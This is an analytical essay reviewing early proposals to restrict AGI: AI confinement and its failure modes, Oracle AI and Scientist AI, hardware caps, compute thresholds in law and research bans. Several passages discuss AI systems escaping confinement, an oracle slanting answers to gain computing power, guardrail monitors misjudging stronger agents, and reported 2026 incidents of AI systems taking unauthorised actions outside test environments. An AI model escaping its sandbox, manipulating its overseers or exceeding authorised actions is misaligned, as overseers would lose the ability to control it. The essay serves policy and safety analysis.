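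He was less successful in predicting how machines would misunderstand people. In 2025 he was still warning that an AI told to eliminate cancer might eliminate people, and he wrote that AI had never demonstrated common sense. But current language models easily recognise that a doctor who asks for a cure doesn't want the patient killed. In 2014 Peter had rightly raised the possibility that software clever enough to take over the world might also understand such things, although a system that understands what people want may still do something else.

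Barrat was most clearly right about competition, even if some of his evidence was poor. He insisted that Google must have a secret AGI project, although its research director, Peter Norvig, denied it. Norvig pointed out that Barrat's only evidence was that Google would like to have AGI. Google then bought DeepMind, a company founded to build AGI, in January 2014. This showed that Barrat was right about what Google wanted, but not that it had a secret project.

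Albergotti reported that companies and consumers "only accelerated" their adoption of AI in the six months after campaigners asked for a pause in 2023. Kirkus Reviews lists OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the competitors in Barrat's second book. But the race has been much more public than Barrat expected. Companies announce that they are trying to build AGI, and they release their models and publish test scores, so rivals have a fair idea of who is ahead, even though companies keep their methods secret. This visibility makes the race easier to regulate, but it is not yet clear whether competition will prevent governments from doing so.

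### A messenger for other people's arguments

Barrat took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good, the idea of AI drives from Omohundro, and much of the rest of his central argument from Yudkowsky. By 2025 Yudkowsky did not need Barrat to explain his ideas to the public, because his own book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was being advertised by its publisher on Apple Books as an "instant New York Times bestseller".

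In 2013, though, it was useful to have someone explain the arguments to a wider audience. Baum remarked that AGI was then "essentially never in the news" and that interest in the danger was confined mainly to science fiction and a small circle of scholars and enthusiasts. Barrat reached people outside that circle. Berke discussed him alongside Kurzweil and Bostrom for a military readership. In 2017, an undergraduate course at Roanoke College quoted Good's paper from Barrat's book, so some students met the original argument through him. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, lists the book as a resource on the 2025 debate about superintelligence.

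His speakers' agency, Wolfman Productions, goes further. Its *Can we Survive Superintelligence?* credits Barrat with bringing the problems of AI "to the world's attention" and says that *TIME* named him among five "very smart people" who thought AI could bring the apocalypse. The agency was trying to sell his talks. The *TIME* list suggests that journalists had begun to treat him as a representative of people worried about AI, but it doesn't show that he persuaded any of the scientists or executives who later spoke out. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared the following year and made a similar case with more academic authority, so the two men's influence is hard to separate, even for someone who had read both.

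Barrat probably widened the audience, at least among general readers and students. He mainly gave them a reason to fear AGI, and they would have had to look elsewhere for a case that governments should stop it.

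## Roman Yampolskiy and the confinement authors

Barrat's Busy Child starts out on an isolated computer, and the isolation fails. Other writers had proposed isolation as a serious safety measure. Yampolskiy's *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012) traces the idea to Eric Drexler, who suggested in 1986 that machines smarter than humans be confined so that people could safely study and use their output.

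Confinement is the mildest of the early restrictions. Its supporters would have let developers build AGI, limiting only what the finished system could access. Developers could watch the system before deciding whether to release it, and benefit from its work in the meantime.

Confinement appealed to people who thought a ban was hopeless. In his 2012 review, Yampolskiy argued that a ban would have to be global and enforceable, and that no world government existed to pass or enforce one. Even if a ban passed, a rogue scientist could ignore it, so he called it "at best a short term solution". The philosopher David Chalmers had heard a similar view at the West Point military academy, where cadets and staff agreed that the US government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

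Confinement was also more respectable than relinquishment. Yampolskiy listed Joy's relinquishment with Theodore Kaczynski's bombing campaign under "Prevention of Development", and linked such efforts to the modern Luddite movement. He expected scientists to accept confinement research much more readily because it drew on fields such as network security and encryption, which were well funded and "highly publishable". Those reasons have more to do with academic careers than with safety, but confinement methods are unlikely to improve if nobody studies them.

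A team can isolate its own machine without anyone's permission, which is an advantage over a treaty, but this doesn't restrain other teams. Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that confinement would solve the general problem only if every successful AGI project used it, at least until someone had built a safe AGI. They doubted that everyone would be that responsible, given the money to be made by releasing a system. To protect the world, confinement would therefore need nearly as much agreement as the ban it was meant to replace.

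### Chalmers's objection

Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, began as something of an enthusiast. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's account of one of his talks, lists four ways he thought people might create ever more intelligent machines. Direct programming was "really hard", learning was "still hard", and copying a human brain would not lead much beyond human intelligence. He thought the most plausible route to superintelligence was simulated evolution, in which AI systems would evolve inside a virtual world that people had made and could monitor. He also thought this was the safest route, provided that nothing could leak out.

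By 2010 he was more doubtful, and wrote that a truly leakproof system was "impossible, or at least pointless". A system that is useful or interesting to people must affect them. They must at least be able to observe it, and observing it passes information from its world into theirs. They may then act on what they have learned, possibly by letting the system out. They would have good reasons to, since many of the benefits of advanced AI depend on giving it access to the outside world.

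This argument shows only that perfect isolation is useless. To show that limited contact is dangerous, it must also assume that the system understands people well enough to influence their decisions. Merely affecting people is not enough, since a weather forecast does that too. The assumption is plausible for a superintelligence but much less so for a weaker system. Chalmers therefore kept confinement for the early stages, where he thought it was almost certainly safer than giving an AI system a physical body.

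He also wanted to keep information about people from reaching the system, since a system that knew nothing about human psychology would find it harder to exploit. Developers abandoned this condition without much debate. Learning turned out to be the method that worked, and today's leading AI systems learn from enormous quantities of human writing. Sotala and Yampolskiy had already noted that a system unaware of human beings might be safer but could do far fewer of the jobs people wanted done.

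Chalmers also raised a moral problem. If the confined systems were conscious, he thought switching off their world would be a form of genocide, so he suggested slowing it down instead. Most later writers on confinement have worried about the machine harming people and have paid little attention to what people might owe it.

In their 2014 survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy largely agreed with Chalmers that confinement could gain time with weaker systems but would fail against far superior ones. They still wanted researchers to develop cheap, ready-made confinement software. They reasoned that a team that built AGI unexpectedly might have spent little on security, and that its first system might be limited enough for simple precautions to work. But they recommended this cautiously, because a team that had installed the software might think it had done its duty. This is a fair worry about any partial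 safeguard, though a careless team seems unlikely to take more care without one.

### Yampolskiy from 2011 to 2016

Yampolskiy never promised much for confinement, even when he was its main technical advocate. In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), he took up Chalmers's problem and proposed a more secure arrangement that "might delay" the harm from superintelligence while people enjoyed the benefits. In the 2012 review, he acknowledged a general consensus that nobody could confine a superintelligence for long, but observed that no one had proved this mathematically. He compared confinement to prisons, which make society safer overall even though some prisoners escape from maximum-security ones. Confinement might likewise give humanity "a little more time to prepare a better response".

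Yampolskiy's views in 2012 were not entirely consistent. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, which first appeared that year, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) called proposals to limit the harm from AI by constraining its behaviour "misguided". They may have meant rules of conduct more than physical isolation. They wanted engineers to build systems that maximise what humans value, which was probably the better response that confinement was supposed to buy time for. In the 2012 review, Yampolskiy thought a fundamentally friendly system was very likely to work if someone built it correctly, although nobody knew how.

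In 2014, as co-author of the survey, he rejected relinquishment as unworkable and supported confinement as a first line of defence. Two years later he was much gloomier. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, wrote that confinement and safety engineering were temporary solutions that would at best "delay the full outbreak of problems". (The co-author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is evidently a joke.)

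That sentence is close to what he had written in 2011, but his opinion of everything else had changed. By 2016 he thought the steps towards a friendly AI were "simply impossible". He argued that nobody can program human values into a machine, because they are inconsistent and keep changing. Even if someone could, nobody could prove that a machine that kept rewriting itself would retain them. Delay is valuable when a solution is on its way, but it only postpones the disaster if none exists.

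His use of prisons as an example shows the same shift. In 2012 he cited them as evidence that imperfect security is worth having. In 2016 he included escapes from "supermax prisons" in a long list of security failures, along with forged signatures, hijacked aircraft and robbed banks. Yampolskiy now judged security by whether it could ever fail, because a bank can recover from a robbery but humanity might not recover from a single failure to control a superintelligence.

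Yampolskiy considered a ban on AGI but wrote that there was no "conceivable way" to carry out a strategy of never building it. Hardware was getting cheaper so quickly that a small team or a single inventor might soon be able to build AGI, and he would not have been surprised if the first one was built in a garage. He thought it was neither practical nor desirable to restrict technology as tightly as the Amish do. But he allowed that fear might lead researchers to reduce their efforts, as it had "at least temporarily" with chemical weapons and human cloning.

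The garage prediction is less plausible now that frontier training needs data centres, which weakens the main reason he gave in 2016 for thinking a ban impossible. A small team may one day be able to do what only a large company can do today, but governments would have had years to act first.

He also thought people did not need AGI, which already put him partway to his later position. He wrote that narrow AI could provide "most conceivable benefits", and defined a narrow system as one that could not work in another domain without significant redesign. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, could not sort mail. This compromise is attractive, but it would sacrifice more than he acknowledged. As the 2014 survey had explained, when companies automate more tasks, those that remain require flexibility, and it's cheaper to use one system that can learn many jobs than to redesign a narrow one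 for each. Commercial language models have since confirmed this, as one model can translate, write software and answer legal questions. Narrow systems are still very good at some scientific problems, such as predicting protein shapes, so giving up AGI would not mean giving up all the benefits of AI.

### The claim that nobody can control superintelligence

The year after he signed the pause letter, Yampolskiy published *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), in which he argued that nobody had shown that people could control superintelligence, and that developers should not build it without such proof. He now recommended the strategy he had dismissed as inconceivable in 2016. This is less of a reversal than it looks, because he could believe that restriction was needed and still doubt that it would happen. In interviews in 2025, he put more hope in persuading developers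 that superintelligence would kill them too than in passing laws.

Those interviews probably reached far more people than the book. Joe Rogan and Steven Bartlett, whose podcasts have audiences in the millions, both gave Yampolskiy a long and largely sympathetic hearing. He has put the chance that superintelligence will destroy humanity at above 99 per cent. Few of his colleagues agree. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed several thousand AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was between 5 and 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. Those figures are alarming, but far lower than his. The researchers were also guessing, and could be wrong.

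His argument has a gap between the claim that nobody can guarantee control and the claim that control will almost certainly fail. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker had stated the first as a "Fundamental Theorem of Security": every security system will eventually fail, and if yours has not failed, "just wait longer". They offer examples but no proof, so it is not a mathematical theorem. No observation could refute it, because a system that has worked for a century may still fail tomorrow.

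Even if the principle is true, the outcome depends on how often failures happen and whether they become rarer. If the chance of losing control stayed at 1 per cent a year, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a century and less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through five, which would justify Yampolskiy's pessimism. But if the annual risk started at 1 per cent and halved every ten years as people learned more, the chance of never losing control would be about 82 per cent. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show that someone can accept that perfect safety is impossible without accepting that disaster is nearly certain.

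Yampolskiy's best reply, which Yudkowsky shares, is that the first failure would leave no survivors to learn from it, so a superintelligence could be tested only once. This argument is most persuasive if superintelligence arrives suddenly. If systems improve step by step, developers can learn from the failures of weaker ones, although the lessons may not carry over to a much more intelligent system.

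Yampolskiy also compared machines with people. Humans are the only general intelligence we know, and thousands of years of education, law, religion and punishment have not made them safe. Since people are unsafe despite having human values, he doubted that giving a machine those values would make it safe. This is a good reason to worry about one machine with enormous power, and he pointed to what dictators do. But societies mostly survive dangerous people because no individual can defeat everyone else. The comparison therefore supports limiting the power of any AI system at least as well as it supports the claim that control is impossible.

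Yampolskiy was less convincing when he suggested that a superintelligence might reason its way out of being friendly to humans, as some people raised to serve God lose their faith. Many intelligent people keep their faith, and hardly any parents reason themselves out of loving their children. People who abandon a belief usually have evidence against it or another value that conflicts with it. He needed to explain why a machine would treat its concern for people as a bias to remove rather than as one of its goals.

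None of these objections shows that developers know how to control superintelligence. Yampolskiy's demand for evidence before they build it is reasonable even if his estimate of the risk is far too high, because a company that risks everyone's life should be able to show that the risk is small. It is harder to say how much evidence would be enough. If he wants a guarantee, no developer could satisfy him, and his condition amounts to a permanent ban.

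### What became of confinement

Isolated test environments are now routine at AI companies. Engineers use them to run code that an AI system has written, or to test, without exposing a real target, whether it can carry out a cyberattack. The cheap, ready-made software that the 2014 survey called for now exists, but the confinement authors can't take much of the credit. Engineers isolated untrusted programs long before anyone worried about AGI, and Yampolskiy had himself borrowed the "confinement problem" from computer security.

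The purpose of confinement has also changed. Drexler and Chalmers imagined keeping a powerful system isolated until people had good reason to trust it. Companies now isolate a system for particular tests, then sell access to it, often with a connection to the internet. They do so because, as Chalmers and the survey pointed out, a system with more access is more useful. Confinement has largely disappeared as a restriction on what developers release.

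In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their systems had taken unauthorised actions outside test environments, and both companies paused some of their work. The incidents count against the more hopeful half of the old consensus, that confinement would work on weaker systems. It can work, but only if people set it up correctly every time, and the companies that failed had more money and expertise than most. The incidents do not confirm the prediction that a superintelligence would escape, because these systems were not superintelligent. They also do not show that the systems wanted freedom or power, since a system may cross a boundary in the course of an assigned task, or because people set the boundary up badly.

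### From Oracle AI to Scientist AI

An Oracle AI is a hypothetical AGI that only answers questions. Bostrom proposed the idea, and its supporters hoped an oracle could help people design a safe system that acted freely. The survey classed it as internal design, but it was still a restriction because developers would have to give up building machines that act on their own.

Sotala and Yampolskiy thought an oracle might be less safe than it sounds. A system whose goal is to answer accurately could benefit from more computing power, so it might slant its answers to obtain some. One whose goal is to answer as many questions as possible might steer people towards easy ones. Both problems arise because the oracle has a goal that its answers can serve. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building something more like a calculator, which would compute what people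 asked for and pursue no goal of its own.

Their other objections were about why owners might let the machines decide. Financial traders could not wait for a person to check each decision if their competitors' machines acted in a fraction of a second. Armies were already planning for soldiers to supervise robotic weapons instead of approving every shot. Even if people kept the authority to decide, they might stop using it. The survey cites a warning that APACHE, a program that advised doctors, would in effect be making the decisions once doctors trusted it enough to follow its recommendations automatically. An official who wanted to avoid blame would also have a reason to do whatever the machine advised.

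Events have largely supported the prediction that owners would not keep oracles limited to answering questions. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could do little except reply to messages. Within three years, several companies were selling similar models that could browse the web, operate software and work on a task for hours. Chatbots were never oracles in the full sense, because they were not AGI and nobody had designed them to have no goals. But their owners could have sold only systems that answer questions, and they chose to sell systems that act as well.

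Bengio returned to the idea in 2025, when he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" designed to understand the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities to show how uncertain the answers were. They described the system as non-agentic, meaning it would not have goals of its own or plan actions to achieve them. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, the same year to develop it.

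Scientist AI is related to Oracle AI and is closest to Karnofsky's calculator. The main difference is the intended source of safety. An oracle is defined as a system that only answers questions, so it could still have all sorts of goals. Bengio wants to train a system that has no goals for its answers to serve. If this works, it would address the slanted answers that worried Sotala and Yampolskiy. It may not work, because training can produce tendencies that nobody intended, and a system that is very good at predicting how people behave might be hard to distinguish from one that is trying to influence them.

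Bengio also proposes using the system as a guardrail for AI agents, which the oracle's supporters did not emphasise. It could estimate the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and block the action if the chance was too high. Stuart Armstrong had suggested something similar in 2007, a chain of AI systems in which each would check a slightly more intelligent one and people would check the weakest. Yampolskiy objected that this replaced one very difficult problem with a harder one, since every system in the chain might misjudge the next. A single guardrail involves fewer checks that could fail, but it still has to assess an agent that may be more capable than it is.

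The objections about owners apply to Scientist AI almost unchanged. Someone with a system that predicts the results of actions can ask it which action would best achieve a goal, then write a program to carry out that action. A company that refused to do this might lose customers to one that did. Bengio's proposal gives cautious developers an alternative to building an autonomous superintelligence, in more detail than Joy or Yampolskiy did. But it cannot stop less cautious developers from building one.

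## Restricting computer hardware

Anthony Berglas wanted to make powerful computers illegal, which would restrict everyone, whereas Bengio's Scientist AI can help only developers who choose to build it. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, Berglas (2008) called for a moratorium on faster chips to "starve any Artificial Intelligence of computing power". He feared that existing machines might already be powerful enough for AI, so he ideally wanted governments to weaken new processors and destroy old ones too.

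Berglas's proposal would have changed daily life more than any other early proposal. He thought people could manage with 10-megahertz processors and a megabyte of memory, about what a desktop computer had in 1990, and would lose little except games with elaborate graphics. This was optimistic even in 2008, when weather forecasters and hospital scanners already depended on much faster machines.

### Berglas's reasons

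Berglas feared an intelligence explosion like the one Good had described, and he doubted that the difficulty of writing the first self-improving program would protect anyone. The human genome would fit on a compact disc, which holds about 700 megabytes. He assumed that 1.5 per cent of the genome encodes genes, that a tenth of those genes concern intelligence, and that humans and chimpanzees differ in 1 per cent of that tenth. That leaves about 0.01 megabytes. He reasoned that if so little information separates an ape from a person, a few clever insights might produce AI quite suddenly.

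The calculation doesn't show this, because a solution's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. A short password, for example, can take centuries to guess. But his conclusion has held up better than his argument, since the code that trains a language model is fairly short and most of the expense comes from running it on enormous numbers of chips.

Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that Berglas suggested stopping AGI research as well as outlawing hardware. His own text, at least in the January 2012 draft, doesn't support that. He compared preventing people from building intelligent computers to stopping the spread of knowledge, and thought a small team of programmers anywhere could take the last step. He wanted to control chips because making them requires large investments, ultra-pure silicon and many kinds of specialist. He also expected friendly AI research to continue under the moratorium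 and have more time to succeed, though he thought friendly AI was probably "wishful thinking".

Berglas used nuclear fuel as his precedent. He wrote that it is relatively easy to make an atomic bomb from plutonium or highly enriched uranium but much harder to make the fuel, and "that is why we are alive today." Nobody would welcome a cheap car that ran on plutonium. The comparison works quite well for chip factories but badly for chips, because his plan would have required governments to take back processors that households had been allowed to buy, and households were never allowed to buy plutonium.

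He also undermined the milder half of his plan, a ban on faster chips. Desktop computers could understand speech almost as well as people, and he thought this task used well over 0.01 per cent of the brain. He inferred that a machine ten thousand times faster than a desktop would match the whole brain, and that engineers could easily build one soon. AI researchers lacked only the software. If he was right, the ban would have come too late, and only destroying existing machines would have made much difference.

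Berglas's full remedy would have been extremely effective against the large training runs that developers went on to use. Such a run now takes 10²⁵ operations or more. A billion of his 10-megahertz computers, each performing one operation per cycle and cooperating perfectly, would need about 32 years to perform that many. The objection to his plan is that no government would impose it.

Sotala and Yampolskiy report in a footnote that Berglas had told them he no longer believed anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI. They do not give his reasons or suggest that he had come to think AGI was less dangerous.

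Almost nobody has taken up Berglas's remedy since. The forum post *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans* comes closest. It gives a back-of-the-envelope estimate that 64 kibibytes of storage would definitely be too little for an AGI to gain independence, and that 2 mebibytes would very likely be too little. Berglas's one-megabyte limit falls between the two. Such a limit would be much less reassuring if people could link many small machines together.

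### Branwen's chip factories

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen identified the same weak point independently. He noted in *Slowing Moore's Law* that he had discovered Berglas's proposal only after writing the essay.

Unlike Berglas, who wanted to prevent AGI, Branwen was comparing two routes to superhuman intelligence: copying a human brain into software and building an AGI from scratch. Estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a brain ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ operations per second, whereas a well-designed AGI might need far less. Slower chips would therefore delay brain emulation and make it more likely that AGI came first.

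He also declined to argue that anyone should slow the chip industry, and asked only whether such a policy could work. He wrote that "poverty kills" and that any delay in economic growth does too, so the case for intervention would have to be very solid, and he could not make it.

He thought chip production could be restricted because so few companies could make advanced chips. Twenty manufacturers could make older 130-nanometre chips, but only five could make the 20- or 22-nanometre chips that were new in 2012. The cost of a factory had risen from about $1.5 billion in 1998 to $5 billion in 2010. One factory drew around 60 megawatts of electricity, and a large one could have 40 miles of pipe for ultrapure water. A competitive chip factory could not stay hidden the way drug laboratories can, since those are small and use old, simple methods.

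Branwen considered the objection that regulation would only drive the industry into smaller, scattered factories. He replied that mass production saved so much money that scattering would itself raise prices and slow progress, "exactly as intended". As evidence that setbacks can last, he cited the 2011 floods in Thailand, which then had about a quarter of the world's hard drive manufacturing capacity. The storage company Backblaze did not get back to its earlier cost per gigabyte for two years. However, the main manufacturers were also merging during that time, so it is hard to say how much of the delay the floods caused.

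His premise has held up better than his cost forecast. He thought a leading factory might cost more than $100 billion in the 2020s or 2030s. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2023) puts the cost at up to $20 billion, well below what it would have been if costs had doubled every three or four years since 2010. But the industry became even more concentrated than he described. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still compete to make the most advanced processors, and all three buy their most important machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

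Branwen's assumption that AGI would depend mainly on better software has held up less well. Progress came largely from using more chips, while brain emulation remains far off. Slowing the chip industry in 2012 would probably have delayed the route that he expected a slowdown to benefit.

He was encouraged that nuclear weapons had spread much less than people once expected, and that newer nuclear states had built relatively crude bombs. He concluded that governments can control cutting-edge technology more easily than older, simpler technology. Yet he thought China was very unlikely to join any restriction on chips, because its government's authority rested on economic growth and it saw international agreements as tools of a system stacked against it. He also thought advanced chip factories might be operating in mainland China by the 2040s, and that the rest of the world would then have no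 easy way to restrict them.

### What governments have done

People who disagree about regulation now largely accept Branwen's premise. Scher and colleagues rely on the concentrated supply chain to keep track of new chips. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, an article in the newsletter *From the New World*, accepts the premise too, although its writer distrusts licensing and central agencies. It calls hardware restrictions "by far the most feasible" kind that would not override individual rights, partly because a count of operations treats all companies alike. There is no sign that governments got the idea of restricting hardware from Branwen, and the United States had already restricted computer exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War.

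A government can use hardware to hold back a rival, to decide which developers must meet certain duties, or to limit everyone to the same level. Only a limit on everyone resembles what Berglas wanted, and no country has adopted one.

| Measure | What it does | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls (2022) | Restrict sales of advanced chips to China | In force, but looser than in 2023 |
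| US executive order (2023) | Required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk | In force |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Sets transparency duties for developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Sets similar duties, also above 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect in January 2027 |

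The US uses export controls to hold back a rival, China. In October 2022 it required licences for selling China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell just within the limits, and a year later the government tightened the rules to cover those too. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have extended chip licensing to most of the world, but the Trump administration dropped it in May before companies had to comply. Trump's officials then let Nvidia resume selling China a weakened chip, the H20. In January 2026 they stopped presuming that applications to sell the more powerful H200 would be refused and began to consider each one individually.

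These controls support Branwen's claim that a state can use the supply chain for leverage, since Washington persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking equipment too. They are weaker evidence that anyone could cap AI development worldwide. American companies remained free to train models of any size. US prosecutors have also charged several people with smuggling chips to China, so controlling a few factories does not guarantee control over where every chip ends up. The controls are meant to hold China back, but they also give it a strong reason to build its own chip industry. If it succeeds, chip production will no longer be concentrated enough to make a worldwide cap conceivable.

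Most of the other measures impose duties on those who exceed a computation threshold. Under President Biden's order of October 2023, developers had to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days at full speed. The order did not require anyone to ask permission, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

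The European Union went further. A company whose model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can try to persuade the Commission that its model does not pose a systemic risk. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine companies a year later. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have imposed stricter duties, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because he thought focusing on the largest models might give people a false sense of security about smaller ones.

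All of these laws let developers train a model of any size as long as they meet the duties attached to it. This is ordinary regulation, which the 2014 survey supported. Lawmakers chose to count computing operations more for convenience than to stop AGI.

Campaigners and researchers have proposed limits that would apply to everyone. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) called for hard national and international limits on computation, verified by security features in the hardware. Anthony Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, so the proposal shows how far the institute's leadership had moved beyond a six-month pause. The forum post *We need a hardware moratorium now* is closer to Berglas's position. It argues that nobody can control the spread of data and algorithms, and that a data centre is easy to hide, unlike a chip factory. This exaggerates how easily someone could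 hide a data centre large enough for frontier training, which may use as much electricity as a city. The argument is more convincing for small clusters, which become more important as training methods improve.

### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of capability with less computation. If the amount required falls by a factor of g each year, a threshold set at C operations today must fall to C/gᵗ after t years to cover the same capability. The table shows where a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have to be after three years. The last column shows how long 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take to complete a run of that size if each performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about half its peak speed. A cluster of 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025 and is the largest that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites. It would take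 about 40 years to complete the original 10²⁵ operations.

| Yearly factor (g) | Threshold after three years | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | About 18 months |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10²² | About 10 weeks |
| 16 | 2.4 × 10²¹ | Three and a half days |

The lowest rate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who studied models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, falling by a factor of nearly 3 per year. Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly factors between about 1.8 and 5.3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, combined the results of many tests into a single scale and estimated a higher factor of about 6 per year.

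The highest rate in the table comes from Aaron Scher, who also worked on MIRI's draft treaty. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he looked at the models that had reached each level of capability with the least computation. The median rate of improvement was 16× per year, and a weighted average was 60×. Scher warned that his quick analysis might contain major mistakes.

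The 2024 estimate covers only the initial stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, whereas Scher's also includes improvements from later stages. Small models may also look efficient because their developers trained them on the answers of larger ones, and the usual figures leave out the computation the larger model required. Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the measured improvement appears only at large scale, so developers with little hardware may have gained much less than the averages suggest. A factor of 3 is probably the safest planning assumption for a regulator, but it could be badly wrong.

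Berglas hoped that his remedy might delay annihilation "by a few decades or centuries". A fixed limit would give a much shorter delay at any of these rates. The 16 chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²³ operations in a year. A capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would become possible on them after about 3.4 years at g = 3, 2.1 years at g = 6 and 1.3 years at g = 16. If AGI needed a thousand times more computation than that, the delays would be roughly ten, six and four years. Nobody knows how much computation AGI would need, and no rate of improvement can continue forever.

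This supports Berglas's later doubts, whatever his own reasons were. Governments might monitor every advanced chip factory and still fail, because older chips would become sufficient. To prevent that, they would have to keep lowering the limit until it affected ordinary computers, as Berglas first proposed. But the calculation assumes that the restriction wouldn't affect g, and it probably would. Researchers need computation to test new methods, and under a strict cap they would have no new giant models from which to train small ones. Progress in efficiency would therefore slow, perhaps by a lot. Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips because they don't expect a hardware cap to be enough.

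The effect on present laws depends on what legislators want a threshold to catch. If they are worried about a specific ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If they want to supervise only the most advanced models, it may need to rise to avoid covering more and more ordinary products, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long.

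The difference already mattered in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 and the model's performance alarmed American investors. Scher and colleagues estimate that its training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the European threshold and a twenty-fifth of the American one.

The European Union partly anticipated this problem. The Commission can change the threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware, and it can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent to those of models above it. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the state's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. Training computation is also becoming a less complete measure of what a system can do, because many recent models perform better when they use more computation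 on each answer, which a threshold based only on training operations does not count.

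## Outlawing AGI research

A cap on hardware becomes less effective as researchers find methods that need less hardware, so a government that wanted the cap to keep working would also have to stop some of that research. Several writers proposed or considered doing so before 2015. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe these writers' ideas, and the objections raised at the time, in their 2014 survey.

### McKibben, Weng and Wilson

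In *Enough*, McKibben supported his call to stop AGI research with examples of societies that had abandoned other technologies. China gave up seafaring in the 1400s and Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s. More recently, Western countries abandoned the pesticide DDT, the CFCs that damage the ozone layer, and genetically modified crops.

Sotala and Yampolskiy dismissed these examples in a sentence. Japan fought in the Second World War, China now has a navy, and American farmers widely grow genetically modified crops. DDT and CFCs had reasonable substitutes, but AGI probably has none.

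The point about Japan is less damaging than it looks. Its rulers kept guns to a minor role for some two centuries, and most people who want to halt AGI would welcome a delay that long. The more serious problem is that China and Japan each acted alone, and in the nineteenth century foreign warships forced both to open their ports. A government that fears falling behind a rival would take this as a reason to keep working on AGI.

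CFCs are McKibben's best example, because almost every country agreed to phase them out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and largely did so. Scher and colleagues cite the same protocol in their 2025 draft agreement, but only to show that a government can make private companies comply with a treaty. The survey's objection still applies, because CFC manufacturers had alternatives to sell.

Yueh-Hsuan Weng and his co-authors considered a ban for a different reason. They thought AGI would force society to replace human-centred values with a dual set of values for humans and robots. The ban could be permanent, or it could last until someone had worked out how to settle conflicts between the two sets of values.

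Grant Wilson's proposal was much more detailed. He wanted a treaty covering AGI and other potentially dangerous research, under which a body of experts would decide whether there was a "reasonable level of concern". If so, states would have to regulate the research or even prohibit it temporarily. Wilson also wanted ethical oversight bodies for researchers, monitoring for abuse, and a mechanism to oversee scientific publications, which comes close to Joy's limits on knowledge. Richard Posner, an American judge, had suggested a similar scheme for the United States alone, in which a federal board could forbid projects that posed an undue risk to human survival.

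Wilson's experts would probably conclude today that there is reasonable concern. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperforms humans at every task. But states could then meet their obligations with fairly mild regulation, so the treaty might have produced something like the European AI Act instead of a halt.

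The sociologist James Hughes made the most direct case against outlawing AGI, arguing that a ban would only move the work to other countries. He also thought the treaty against biological weapons was a bad precedent, because no country had given up peaceful biotechnology such as vaccine research, and AGI had no clear line between safe and dangerous work. Other writers expected AGI projects to be easy to hide. Ben Goertzel and a co-author thought governments might act only after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made AGI seem real to the public, and that human-level AGI might then arrive before diplomats could finish a treaty.

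### The superintelligence statement

The idea of a prohibition returned in October 2025 with far better-known supporters. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence at least until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's launch on October 22.

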